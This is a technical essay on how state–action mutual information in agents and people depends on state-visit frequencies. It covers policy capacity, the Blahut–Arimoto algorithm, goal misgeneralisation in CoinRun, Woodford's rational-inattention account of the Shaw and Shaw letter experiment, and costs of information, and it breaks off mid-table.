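Letting an agent influence which states it visits can also be useful. Van Dijk and Polani repeated their lily-pad experiment, updating the weights during training to match the policy. The best-performing policy then used 1.04 bits per step. When they also made the agent account for the information its future decisions would use, the figure fell to 0.78 bits with no loss of performance. This agent took the northern land route whenever it could and so avoided the nearby lily pads. A penalty with fixed weights does not fall when an agent avoids demanding states in this way.

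### Different distributions in training and measurement

The penalty used in training and the figure reported afterwards can both be called "mutual information between states and actions" even when they use different distributions of states. Grau-Moya and colleagues use discounted visits in their theory, but their algorithm samples states without discounting. They acknowledge that this common shortcut gives a biased estimate of the objective.

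In their theory, Leibfried and Grau-Moya use a state distribution that does not depend on the policy, but in their experiments with simulated robots they use a replay memory. They train the baseline on the actions in the memory, so the penalty compares the current policy with a mixture of its current and earlier versions. This may be a reasonable way to stabilise learning, but the average penalty need not equal I(S;A) for the final policy.

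Wu and Sims state an objective that subtracts policy complexity once, outside the discounted sum of rewards. Their per-step penalty is instead discounted along with the reward, so later decisions count less. Their evaluation gives early and late decisions the same weight. It therefore describes behaviour across complete episodes better, but it differs from the discounted penalty that the agent learned to keep low.

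For the corridor policy, a training log that weights all states equally would show 0.811 bits, and an evaluation that pools decisions from many runs would show 0.592 bits. A reader who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the agent had become simpler after training.

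## When the visited states change but the policy does not

In the corridor, one policy gave six different figures under six sets of weights. The weights can also change over time. If objects start turning up in different places, a robot's state–action information can change even though its policy does not. Anyone comparing two measurements therefore needs to know how much of the difference comes from the weights.

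### A formula for the change

Let d be the old distribution of states and d′ the new one, and let m and m′ be the action marginals they produce. As noted earlier, measuring divergences from a baseline other than the true marginal raises their average by the divergence of the true marginal from that baseline. Under the new weights, the true marginal is m′. Taking the old marginal m as the baseline and rearranging gives

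I under d′ = Σₛ d′(s) D(π(·|s)‖m) − D(m′‖m)

The first term averages the states' old divergences, weighting each by how often the state now occurs. It rises if the agent spends more time in states where its behaviour differs strongly from its old overall action frequencies. The second term corrects for the change in those frequencies, since an action that used to be unusual may have become common. This correction subtracts a divergence, which is never negative, so it cannot raise the measured information.

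The robot that turns toward every object starts with half of the objects on each side, so its action distribution in every state diverges from the marginal m by 1 bit. The first term is therefore 1 bit whatever the new state weights are. If 90% of the objects are now on the left, the robot turns left 90% of the time, and D(m′‖m) is 0.531 bits. The measured information is then 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits.

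Another robot from earlier turns toward red objects and tosses a coin for blue ones. Here the first term can move too:

| Robot | Change in the objects | Change in first term | Correction | I(S;A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns toward every object | From half to 90% on the left | 0 | −0.53 | From 1 to 0.47 bits |
| Tosses a coin for blue | From half to 90% red | +0.40 | 0 | From 0.50 to 0.90 bits |
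| Tosses a coin for blue | From half to 90% red, and from half to 89.3% on the left | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0.50 bits both times |

(Colour and side are independent throughout.) In the last row, the objects have changed a great deal and the figure has not moved.

The sizes of the first term and the correction depend on which distribution comes first. If the first robot's objects go back from 90/10 to 50/50, the measured information rises by 0.531 bits. The first term adds 1.268 bits and the correction subtracts 0.737, because turning right was rare under the old weights and each right turn therefore counted for 3.32 bits. An analyst who wants a split that only changes sign when the order is reversed can use the change in H(A) minus the change in H(A|S). For this robot, the whole change is then in H(A), in both directions.

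### Pooling records from different periods

For a fixed policy, I(S;A) is concave in the state distribution d, so a mixture of two state distributions gives at least as much information as the average of what each gives separately, weighted by their shares of the mixture. This follows from the formula because its first term is linear in the new weights and the correction never raises the total above that term, whichever starting distribution is used. *Extremization*, a set of course notes on information theory, gives a version of this argument and two other short proofs.

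If the first robot meets objects only on the left in the morning and the same number only on the right in the afternoon, its states and actions share 0 bits of information in each half of the day and 1 bit over the whole day. In general, the information measured over all periods together equals the average of the information measured within each period, plus the information that the period gives about the action.

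*Double variational principle for mean dimension of ℤᴷ-actions* (2023) states that the information is concave in the state distribution when the policy is fixed, and convex in the policy when the state distribution is fixed. Pooling records can therefore raise the information above the average of the separate records if only the state distribution changed, or lower it below that average if only the policy changed. For example, a robot that turns toward objects in the morning and away from them in the afternoon, with objects equally common on both sides all day, has 1 bit in each half of the day but 0 bits over the whole day.

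(Concavity also makes it easier to find a policy's capacity, the highest figure that any weights can give, because a search that keeps moving uphill can't get stuck on a lower peak.)

### Breaking a correlation

The formula requires π(a|s) to stay the same for the chosen state variable, but π(a|s) can change even when the agent does not. In the earlier example, the objects' colour matched their side 90% of the time, with mostly red ones on the left and mostly blue ones on the right. If someone shuffles the colours so that colour and side become independent, the robot still turns toward every object.

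Side still gives 1 bit about the turn, but the information from colour falls from 0.531 bits to 0. An analyst who recorded only colour would therefore see all of the measured information disappear, although the policy is the same.

The formula can't account for this drop because it treats the average policy for each colour as fixed, and that average changed. Half of the objects are still red, and the robot still turns left half of the time, so both terms in the formula stay the same.

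The formula is safest when applied to a description that is action-sufficient under both distributions, such as side. If the record contains only a coarse description and the action frequencies within one of its states have changed, the agent may have changed, or the mixture of situations inside that state may have. Only a finer record or an experiment can distinguish these two explanations.

### States that never came up

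A policy can look constant because the states in which it would act differently never occurred. Suppose a robot trains in a warehouse where every object comes from the left. If it turns toward every object, it turns left each time, as would a robot that can only turn left. Both have exactly 0 bits of state–action information, and a longer record from the same warehouse would not distinguish them.

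The formula fails in this case too. Under the old weights the robot never turned right, so m(right) is zero and the divergence in the unseen state is infinite. The entropy version still works. For the robot that turns toward every object, the figure is h(ε) when a share ε of the objects comes from the right:

| Share from the right | Turns toward every object | Always turns left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
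| 1% | 0.081 bits | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

More generally, suppose a share ε of an agent's decisions now takes place in states it never visited before, and the old states keep their relative frequencies. With n possible actions, the new measured information is at least (1 − ε) times the old value, and exceeds that minimum by at most h(ε) + ε log₂ n. For two actions and 1% of decisions in new states, it exceeds the minimum by at most 0.091 bits. The measured information can therefore change little whatever the agent does in the new states, even if its behaviour makes it useless or dangerous there.

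### The coin that never moved

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem in a series of experiments on goal misgeneralisation, although they described it in terms of goals and rewards rather than bits. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. Hitting an obstacle on the way is fatal. The levels vary widely, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves, but the coin is always at the far right.

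Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places the character could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

No measurement of state–action information on the training levels could have predicted this. The coin's position relative to the end of the level never varies, so as a state variable it carries 0 bits about any agent's actions. The coin's distance from the character may carry well over 0 bits. But the coin lies next to the end wall, so the distance to the wall carries the same information, and either distance adds nothing once the other is known. This is the same problem as in the colour example, except that here the correlation is perfect.

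At least three rules fit the training behaviour: go to the coin, go to the wall, and go right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the last two by using levels where the character could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

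Success rates can also overstate how well an agent has learned a goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with moved coins, but a rule that cycled at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. That rule ignores the screen, so its state–action information is 0 bits. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. One of the paper's examples supports this reading, because the agent jumps against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind it.

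A little variation in training can change what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in it. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

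The same small amount of variation may be too little for measurement. If the coin-seeking and right-moving rules called for different actions in only 2% of decisions, a figure averaged over all decisions could be almost the same for both. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) evaluates agents separately on "distinguishing" levels, where the intended goal and the substitute call for different behavior, and on the remaining levels. In two of its maze tasks, every training method did well on the non-distinguishing levels. The methods differed on the distinguishing levels, where the agents that missed the true goal were still capable enough to reach the substitute. State–action information also needs a separate figure for the distinguishing levels.

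An agent's behaviour can be consistent even in states it has not visited. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then gave them mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The simplest agents' training did not determine which of two unfamiliar objects they should prefer. Yet when Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

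On the whole, shape mattered more than colour to these agents. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, colour mattered more. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In both cases, the target's colour and shape were constant during training, so each carried 0 bits about the actions. Researchers could find the preferences only by testing the agents with new objects.

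### When people changed and the figure did not

The policy can also change while the measured information stays the same, as in an experiment by Lai and Gershman. In the first key-pressing task their 200 participants completed, each of three images had a different best key. In one block, each image appeared 30 times. In the other, one randomly chosen image appeared 90 times and the other two 30 times each, so the frequencies were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The reward function was the same in both blocks.

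Suppose a participant has a fixed probability of pressing the best key and divides any errors evenly between the other two. The expected figures are:

| Accuracy | Equal frequencies | One image 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.585 bits | 1.371 bits |
| 84% | 0.791 bits | 0.666 bits |
| 80% | 0.663 bits | 0.557 bits |

At 80% accuracy, the action distribution for each image diverges by 0.663 bits from the even marginal of the first block, so reweighting the images does not change the average divergence. The measured information falls by 0.106 bits, entirely because of the correction for the new marginal.

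Measured policy complexity did not fall. It was slightly higher with unequal frequencies, but the difference between the blocks was not significant (t(199) = −0.829, p = 0.408). This doesn't prove that the two averages are equal. But if people were about 80% accurate, complexity should have fallen by 0.106 bits, and a fall that large is hard to reconcile with the data. It would lie inside the 95% confidence interval only if individual differences between blocks had a standard deviation above 1.3 bits, when complexity itself cannot exceed 1.585 bits. At 60% accuracy, the expected fall would be just 0.035 bits, which would have been harder to detect.

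The blocks also had different lengths, 90 trials and 150. Lai and Gershman used a Bayesian estimator, but the error from simple counting gives an idea of the possible bias. Simple counting would overstate the information by about 0.03 bits in the shorter block and 0.02 in the longer one. This difference would make a fall from the shorter block to the longer one look larger, so it couldn't explain why none appeared.

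Other measurements show that people's policies did change. Average reward was higher when image frequencies were unequal (t(199) = −4.853, p < 0.001), and choices were less random given the image. A fixed policy would not produce either result on average, because the frequent image was chosen at random. In the block with unequal frequencies, participants who made an error on a rarer image tended to press the key that was right for the frequent image, although the other wrong key gave the same reward. They had no such preference in the block with equal frequencies. The effect was small (Cohen's d of 0.25 for one rare image and 0.15 for the other), but it appeared for images that people had seen equally often in both blocks.

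Lai and Gershman attribute the extra reward to policy compression, in which people make better use of a limited amount of information. More practice with the frequent image may explain some of it, but the policy was different under either explanation.

The table shows that such changes can nearly cancel out. When a person's accuracy rises from 80% to 84% as the frequencies become unequal, the measured information goes from 0.663 to 0.666 bits. Lai and Gershman's theory offers a possible reason for the cancellation. If an agent has a fixed limit on its information, its best policy changes with the frequencies, but its measured information stays at the limit as long as it uses its full capacity. Constant measured information would then be evidence of a constant limit, and the policy would have to change to keep the information at that limit.

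Sociologists have the same problem when they measure segregation. Elbers (2021), in *A Method for Studying Differences in Segregation Across Time and Space*, uses the mutual information between, for example, occupation and gender. Occupation corresponds to the state and gender to the action. If a heavily segregated occupation grows, measured segregation can rise even if the share of women in every occupation stays the same. Elbers points out that a change in composition may also offset a change in "pure" segregation, leaving the total constant.

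How the total divides between the two causes depends on which is changed first. For the person who improves from 80% to 84%, changing the frequencies first gives −0.106 bits for the frequencies and +0.109 for the policy. Changing the policy first gives −0.125 for the frequencies and +0.128 for the policy. Elbers describes two earlier formulas that disagree more seriously. When both are applied to the same example, one gives no change in the structure of segregation and the other gives a decrease.

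Elbers's solution is to define structure by odds ratios, which here compare how strongly two states favour one action over another. Changing how often the states occur does not change these ratios, as it should not. But they are a poor test for a changed policy, because they also stay the same if a person becomes more inclined to press one key in every state, by the same factor relative to the other keys. In Lai and Gershman's model, a more common action gains influence in this way when the weight on reward is held constant. Comparing π(a|s) in each state would detect the change.

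### Did the environment change, or the policy?

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides the interaction between an agent and its environment into five components and calls a change in any of them a shift. It treats changes in which states the agent visits as effects rather than as a separate kind of shift. These effects can come from a shift or from the agent's ordinary learning, which doesn't count as a shift.

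The scheme does not mention state–action information, but it helps to identify what could have moved a figure:

| What changed | Example | Effect on I(S;A) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | The corridor agent starts in cell 5 more often | Through the weights d(s) |
| Transition dynamics | The floor becomes slippery | Through the weights d(s) |
| Observation mechanism | The camera becomes noisier | Through the weights if the state is the observation, and through the average policy if it is a hidden cause |
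| Policy implementation | Engineers store the network's numbers less precisely | Through π(a\|s), and then possibly the weights |
| Reward mechanism | The coin becomes worth less | None, unless the agent keeps learning or observes the reward |
| Learning, which is not a shift | Training continues | Through π(a\|s), and then usually the weights |

An agent with the same learned parameters can still choose differently on new hardware (fourth row). "The policy did not change" should therefore mean that the action probabilities stayed the same, not just that nobody retrained the agent.

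The second row depends on what counts as the action. Wibowo and colleagues treat random noise added after the agent has chosen as part of the transition dynamics. If an analyst records the agent's command, this noise affects the measured information only by changing how often states are visited. If the analyst records the resulting movement instead, the noise will usually reduce the information even when the states are visited as often as before.

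A fall in performance doesn't identify the cause either. In a benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues discuss, researchers trained an agent to control a simulated running robot without noise and then tested it with noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut its score by 84% when added to the observations and by 34% when added to the actions. Training had already ended, so the policy had not changed, but an analyst who saw only the scores might have concluded that the agent had become worse. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to identify an unknown cause from the data.

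In one of their examples, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera is now mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so the change can't be detected from the observations alone.

Now suppose the example describes a robot that always turns toward the side where its camera shows an object. It turns left 70% of the time both before and after the change. The information between the observation and the turn is h(0.3) = 0.881 bits both times. So is the information between the object's true side and the turn, because the true side still determines the turn. The policy from observation to action has not changed either, but the robot now turns away from every object because the camera shows each one on the wrong side.

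## Measures that do not depend on how often states occur

Suppose an agent has two states and two actions. In state 1 it always takes action a, and in state 2 it takes a or b with equal chance. If it meets state 2 in 1% of its decisions, its state–action information is 0.035 bits. If it meets state 2 in 40% of them, the same policy has 0.322 bits, about nine times as much. In general, if w is the share of decisions in state 2, the agent takes b with probability w/2, and

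I(S;A) = h(w/2) − w

because each visit to state 2 leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the action and each visit to state 1 leaves none.

An analyst who wants a result that does not depend on the state weights w can report the largest value that any weights could produce, or fix the weights in advance and publish them. The other option is to list, without averaging, how far the policy in each state is from a fixed action baseline.

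### The capacity of a policy

The capacity of a policy is the largest I(S;A) that it can show under any distribution over the chosen states:

C = max over d of I(S;A)

In the example, h(w/2) − w peaks at w = 0.4, when the agent takes b one fifth of the time. The capacity is h(0.2) − 0.4 = log₂(5/4) = 0.322 bits. Above w = 0.4, more visits to state 2 increase the entropy of the action given the state, w, by more than they increase the overall entropy of the action, h(w/2).

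With many states there is usually no such formula, so analysts compute the capacity numerically. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which, as Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, recounts, Arimoto and Blahut proposed independently about 50 years ago. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, set it out for a general channel. For a policy, the steps are:

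1. Give every state a positive weight. Equal weights are the usual start.
2. Compute the action marginal m(a) under the current weights.
3. Compute each state's divergence from that marginal, D(π(·|s)‖m).
4. Multiply each state's weight by 2 raised to the power of its divergence, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Stop if the base-2 logarithm of new weight over old weight is below a chosen tolerance for every state. Otherwise go back to step 2.

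A state in which the agent behaves unusually has a high divergence, so it gains weight. As it becomes more common, the marginal moves toward its action probabilities and its divergence falls. At the maximum, all the states with positive weight have the same divergence, which equals the capacity, and no other state has a higher one. (A state that starts with zero weight would stay at zero, which is why the first step excludes it.)

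For the two-state example, the search runs like this:

| Updates so far | Weight on state 2 | Divergence in state 1 | Divergence in state 2 | I(S;A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 bits | 0.208 bits | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 bits | 0.244 bits | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 bits | 0.271 bits | 0.320 bits |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.331 bits | 0.309 bits | 0.322 bits |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits |

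The information never falls from one update to the next, and the stopping rule guarantees a result within the tolerance of the true capacity. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, the search here stops after six updates, with an actual error below 0.0001 bits.

There is no such guarantee for the weights. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) proves that no computable stopping rule can determine, for every channel, when the weights are close to optimal. An analyst can therefore report that the capacity is 0.322 bits, give or take 0.01, but should be more careful about claiming that the agent would reach it by meeting state 2 in 40% of its decisions. Some channels also have more than one optimal set of weights. For example, the robot that turns toward every object reaches its capacity of 1 bit whenever half of the objects are on each side,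 whatever their colours.

Computing time is rarely an obstacle for a policy that fits in a table. Each update takes a number of operations proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Pinto and Ribeiro ran the method on graphics processors to compute the capacity of a channel that randomly deletes bits, with as many as 2³¹ possible inputs.

Capacity also doesn't change when a state is duplicated. Splitting the corridor's fifth cell by its lamp raised the figure under uniform weights, but the capacity stays at 1 bit because the duplicate adds no new action distribution to the search over weights.

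### A published reference distribution

A simpler method is to fix the weights. The analyst chooses a distribution r(s), publishes it with the list of states, and uses it to compute both the average and the action marginal. With equal weights, the two-state policy scores 0.311 bits however often state 2 occurs in practice. If the figure changes between two dates, the action probabilities must have changed.

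The drawback is that the result depends on the choice of r. A reference that gives state 2 a weight of 1% yields 0.035 bits, and the policy provides no basis for choosing one reference over another. Changes in the policy's behaviour in states to which r gives zero weight also have no effect on the figure.

### A list of per-state divergences

A list keeps apart what an average mixes together. For each state it gives D(π(·|s)‖q), where q is an action baseline that stays the same whatever the agent visits. The baseline matters, as the two-state policy shows:

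| Baseline | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action marginal, state 2 met 1% of the time | 0.007 bits | 2.826 bits |
| Action marginal, state 2 met 40% of the time | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits |
| Fixed, a and b equally likely | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The values in the last row stay constant. With the marginal as baseline, the entry for state 2 falls from 2.826 to 0.322 bits, even though the agent's action probabilities in that state do not change.

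Averaging such a list overstates I(S;A), as does using any baseline other than the marginal distribution of actions. When state 2 occurs 1% of the time, the average is 0.99 bits, while I(S;A) is 0.035 bits. In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) define a family of information measures by choosing the baseline that minimizes the average divergence, and mutual information is one member.

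Because the weighted average of the entries is never less than I(S;A), the largest entry is an upper limit on I(S;A) under any weights, and therefore on the capacity. Finding this limit doesn't require a search. The limit equals the capacity when the baseline makes the largest entry as small as possible. In the example, that baseline is 80% a and 20% b, which gives 0.322 bits in both states.

A list of divergences does not show which actions the agent prefers. Against an even baseline, the robot that turns toward every object gets a divergence of 1 bit for objects on the left and 1 bit for objects on the right. A robot that always turns left gets the same values, even though its state–action information is zero. The analyst should publish the action probabilities next to the divergences, at least for the states that stand out. The baseline must give every action a positive probability, or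 some divergences may be infinite.

### Letters at eight locations

If a theory uses mutual information to measure the effort of attention, the dependence on visits is no longer just a problem for the analyst. The theory then implies that an ability takes little effort if a person rarely uses it. An experiment in *Optimal allocation of cognitive resources to spatial locations* (Shaw and Shaw, 1977) bears on that claim.

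Shaw and Shaw briefly showed four subjects one of three equally likely letters, E, T or V, on a screen and asked them to name it. The letter could appear at any of eight locations equally spaced around an imaginary circle, chosen independently of the letter. Shaw and Shaw told the subjects in advance how likely each location was.

When all eight locations were equally likely, three subjects identified letters about equally well at each one, and Shaw and Shaw could not reject the hypothesis that each subject's error rate was the same at all locations. The fourth subject was erratic and seemed to favour some locations for no useful reason.

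In the other condition, letters appeared most often at the top and bottom of the circle and least often at the far left and right. The layout was still symmetrical, so subjects had reason to keep looking at the centre. The first three subjects became more accurate at the top and bottom and less accurate at the sides. Woodford (2012), in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, argues that they had reallocated attention within the visual field without moving their eyes. A shift in guessing habits would not explain the change, because when a letter appeared at a given location, it was as likely as before to be any particular letter.

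### Why a mutual-information cost predicts equal accuracy

Woodford shows that the standard theory of rational inattention, with mutual information as the cost, can't produce this pattern.

Suppose first that a person can perceive the letter without registering its location. Only the letter affects the reward, so by the invariance under compression described earlier, the best strategy ignores location. The problem then involves only three equally likely letters and does not depend on how often each location occurs.

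Perhaps people can't help noticing where a letter appeared. Let fᵢ be the frequency of location i and eᵢ the error rate there, with errors split evenly between the two wrong letters. Write H₃(e) for the entropy of an answer with probabilities 1 − e, e/2 and e/2. If the percept always includes the location, the information it carries about location and letter is

I = H(location) + log₂ 3 − Σᵢ fᵢ H₃(eᵢ)

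The person minimises the expected number of errors plus a price θ per bit, or Σᵢ fᵢeᵢ + θI. The part that involves location i is

fᵢ [eᵢ − θH₃(eᵢ)]

The frequency multiplies both terms, so it has no effect on the best eᵢ. Accuracy brings less benefit at a location where letters seldom appear, but the mutual information penalty for it is smaller by the same factor. The theory therefore predicts the same accuracy at all eight locations and in both conditions.

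Assuming instead that people have a fixed limit on their total information gives a worse prediction. Uneven frequencies make the location more predictable, so registering it takes fewer bits and leaves more bits for the letter. Accuracy should then rise at every location, but it fell at the sides.

### Capacity as the cost

Woodford's remedy is to charge for what the perceptual channel could transmit, using its capacity in place of the information it carries at the actual frequencies. With location always registered, the capacity is

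C = log₂ 3 + log₂ Σᵢ 2^(−H₃(eᵢ))

The measure no longer depends on how often letters appear at each position, but the expected errors still do. A channel needs as much capacity to identify letters at the far left when they rarely appear there as when they often do, but that capacity prevents fewer errors when they are rare. The best error rate is therefore lower where letters are more common.

Suppose that two locations each occur 25% of the time, four 10% each and two 5% each. Suppose also that one bit counts as much as a third of an error. With that weighting, 80% accuracy would be optimal at every location if all eight occurred equally often.

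| Frequency of the location | Cost: mutual information | Cost: capacity | Cost: information at fixed equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% correct | 91% correct | 97% correct |
| 10% | 80% correct | 75% correct | 73% correct |
| 5% | 80% correct | 60% correct | 53% correct |

Woodford set θ for each subject from the equal-frequency condition and then predicted accuracy in the other condition without adjusting any parameters. The predictions were reasonably close for the first three subjects, and the likelihood ratios in favour of capacity over mutual information exceeded 10²¹, 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰. Mutual information did better for the fourth subject, but both theories fitted very badly.

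Those ratios are strong evidence against the mutual-information cost for these three people. They are much weaker evidence for capacity in particular, because the mutual-information cost predicted no difference between locations, and a fixed reference distribution also makes accuracy follow frequency (last column of the table). La'O (2012), in *Discussion of "Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice"*, raises this point by asking "why max?" and suggests an average over possible distributions instead. La'O also observes that Woodford's cost works like ordinary mutual information with a different weight at each location, though it is more restrictive than choosing those weights freely. The maximum can be read as caution, with the person preparing for the frequencies that would demand the most information.

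Shaw and Shaw had an explanation that needs no information theory. According to Sperling and Dosher's *Strategy and Optimization in Human Information Processing* (1986), Shaw and Shaw adapted a theory the mathematician Koopman developed for military searches, such as aircraft looking for a submarine. A searcher divides a fixed amount of effort among locations. If a target is at a location, effort φ spent there finds it with probability 1 − e^(−φ). Under the best division, the chance of missing a target at any location worth searching is inversely proportional to how often targets appear there, so a location where targets are twice as common should have half the miss rate.

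Another limitation of capacity is that it predicts unequal accuracy only if we assume that people always register the location. If the channel's output is only the reported letter, its capacity is log₂ 3 minus the smallest H₃(eᵢ), so it depends only on the most accurate location. Lowering accuracy elsewhere would not reduce capacity, and the best policy would again be equally accurate everywhere. The fixed reference distribution predicts unequal accuracy with or without that assumption.

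Woodford also cites Laughlin's recordings from a cell in the blowfly's eye, whose response changed most steeply over the contrast levels most common in the fly's surroundings. This makes common levels easier to tell apart. If the logarithm of brightness is normally distributed and errors are penalized by their square, a limit on mutual information allows a percept that is equally precise everywhere, including at levels that almost never occur. A limit on capacity instead leads to a small number of distinct percepts, used mostly to separate the common levels. With a limit of half a bit, there are three, roughly "dark", "moderate" and "bright".

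Woodford later proposed a different alternative with Hébert in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* (Hébert and Woodford, 2020), which makes the cost of information depend on how similar states are. Dean and Neligh found this kind of effect with red and blue balls.

### Costs on experiments and costs on beliefs

The problem with the letters is one case of a general problem that *Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2021) analyses. Statisticians call any procedure that yields signals about the state an experiment, and describe it by the probability of each signal in each state. A policy table has the same form, with actions in place of signals. One tradition defines the cost of information as a function of the experiment, so the cost depends on the table alone. Rational inattention defines it as a function of the change in a person's beliefs, which also depends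 on what the person believed beforehand (the prior).

A blood test that shows for certain whether a patient has a disease conveys 1 bit if the doctor put the probability of disease at 50% beforehand, but only 0.081 bits if the doctor put it at 1%. If the test's cost is proportional to mutual information, it costs about a twelfth as much in the second case, although the laboratory does the same work.

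Denti and colleagues prove that the two kinds of cost are often incompatible. If a cost comes from assigning each experiment a fixed cost, and it shrinks to zero as the prior approaches certainty, it must always be zero. Mutual information shrinks to zero in this way but is not always zero, so it cannot come from fixed costs on experiments.

The difference matters when the prior depends on what other people do, but hardly matters in the many problems where the prior is fixed. Denti and colleagues use Ravid's bargaining game, in which a seller names a price in a complicated contract and a buyer must pay attention to learn it. Suppose the buyer is certain that the price will be 60. The mutual-information cost of checking is then zero, because no check can change a belief held with certainty. The buyer can therefore plan to accept 60 and refuse anything else, and the seller's best reply is to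 charge 60. The same argument works for every price up to the good's value, so the theory does not predict who gets the better deal. Ravid removed this multiplicity by keeping only outcomes that survive small random deviations by the seller.

If the cost depends only on the experiment, no such repair is necessary. In every equilibrium the sale sometimes fails. If it were certain, the buyer would skip reading to save the cost, and the seller could then charge the highest possible price, which is more than the good is worth. The buyer would refuse that price. If the sale sometimes succeeds, the buyer gains on average, and the seller randomizes over prices above and below the good's value.

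Denti and colleagues keep the mathematics of mutual information by computing it at a fixed reference prior and using that value as the cost of information, whatever the person believes. Their reference prior is the same as the published reference distribution. They give every state equal weight but note that any distribution with positive weight on every state would work.

Another solution avoids priors. *The Cost of Information* (2018) defines a cost for experiments, which for a policy would be a weighted sum of the divergences D(π(·|s)‖π(·|s′)) between pairs of states. The measure needs no baseline, but it can be infinite when the agent sometimes takes an action in one state and never takes it in another. In the two-state example, the divergence from state 2 to state 1 is infinite because the agent sometimes takes b in state 2 but never in state 1.

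Some dependence on the prior is reasonable. A doctor might start with a cheap test and order an expensive one only if the first leaves doubt, so the expected cost depends on how likely the first test is to settle the diagnosis. Denti and colleagues show that, at least with two states, such sequences of tests can't generate the mutual-information cost if each test has a fixed price. Other economists have generated it by letting the price of each step depend on current beliefs. Denti and colleagues reply that this still leaves the question of why beliefs should affect the price, now for each step instead of for the whole sequence.

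They also distinguish producing information, such as drilling a test well for oil, from processing it, such as reading the report. They think their approach suits both but call this an empirical question. In reading and perception, expecting an answer could conceivably make it easier to take in.

### What capacity leaves out

States that never occur can determine the capacity. The corridor agent that always starts in cell 1 has 0 bits of measured information over the states it visits, but its capacity is 1 bit because the policy table assigns "left" to a cell the agent never reaches. Any deterministic policy whose table contains k different actions has a capacity of log₂ k bits. With two actions, the capacity is therefore 1 bit whether the table assigns the second action to one state in a million or to half of them.

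For a policy with two actions, the capacity depends only on the states with the highest and the lowest probability of action a. The probabilities in the other states could be all the same or all different without changing the capacity, so capacity is a poor measure of how many distinctions an agent draws.

Capacity also depends on the choice of state variable. In the earlier example where colour matches side 90% of the time, an analyst who records only colour finds a capacity of 0.531 bits, and shuffling the colours reduces it to 0. Maximising over the weights of the colours leaves the mix of sides within each colour unchanged, so that mix still affects the result. Capacity is independent of how often states are visited only if the description is action-sufficient or the mix inside each merged state stays fixed.

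The capacity also depends on which states are allowed, and adding states never lowers it. For the continuous controller a = Ks + noise, the information grows with the spread of the states, so the capacity is infinite if s has no limit. A report of the capacity therefore has to give the allowed range of s.

Capacity is also hard to estimate from behaviour, because the maximisation puts more weight on states with extreme action frequencies, and rarely visited states can look extreme by chance. Suppose a policy chooses between actions a and b by tossing a fair coin in each of 1,000 states, and each state is recorded ten times. On average, about one state will show only a and about one will show only b. If the record contains both kinds of state, the capacity estimated from counts is 1 bit, although the true capacity is 0. The ordinary estimate of I(S;A) from the same record would be off by only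 about 0.08 bits. It is better to compute capacity from the policy's own action probabilities whenever they are available.

### When to use which

I(S;A) under the live distribution still describes typical behaviour better than any of these measures. If an agent meets state 2 once in a hundred decisions, its actions are nearly independent of its state, so 0.035 bits describes its behaviour better than 0.322 bits.

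Capacity is the right measure when a limit has to hold however often each state occurs. An engineer sizing the link to a remote controller before knowing those frequencies needs the capacity, because a link sized for 0.035 bits per decision would be too slow if state 2 became common. Capacity also suits a theory in which the effort goes into keeping an ability ready, as in Woodford's account of attention.

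A published reference distribution is better for tracking one policy over time, for example during training, when the aim is to detect changes in the policy and ignore changes in its surroundings. It works best with an agreed set of situations, such as a standard test suite, so that the analyst does not invent the weights.

The list is the right choice for finding where the agent's behaviour departs from a norm. A safety reviewer who cares about a rare emergency learns little from an average over thousands of ordinary decisions. The list has a separate entry for the emergency, and its value stays the same however rare emergencies are.

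## Comparing two policies and judging a reported number

Suppose an agent chooses between left and right in four states. Policy X goes left only in state 1, and policy Y only in state 4. Both are deterministic, so the information between each policy's states and actions equals the entropy of its actions, which depends only on how often it goes left.

| Weights on states 1 to 4 | Policy X | Policy Y |
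|---|---|---|
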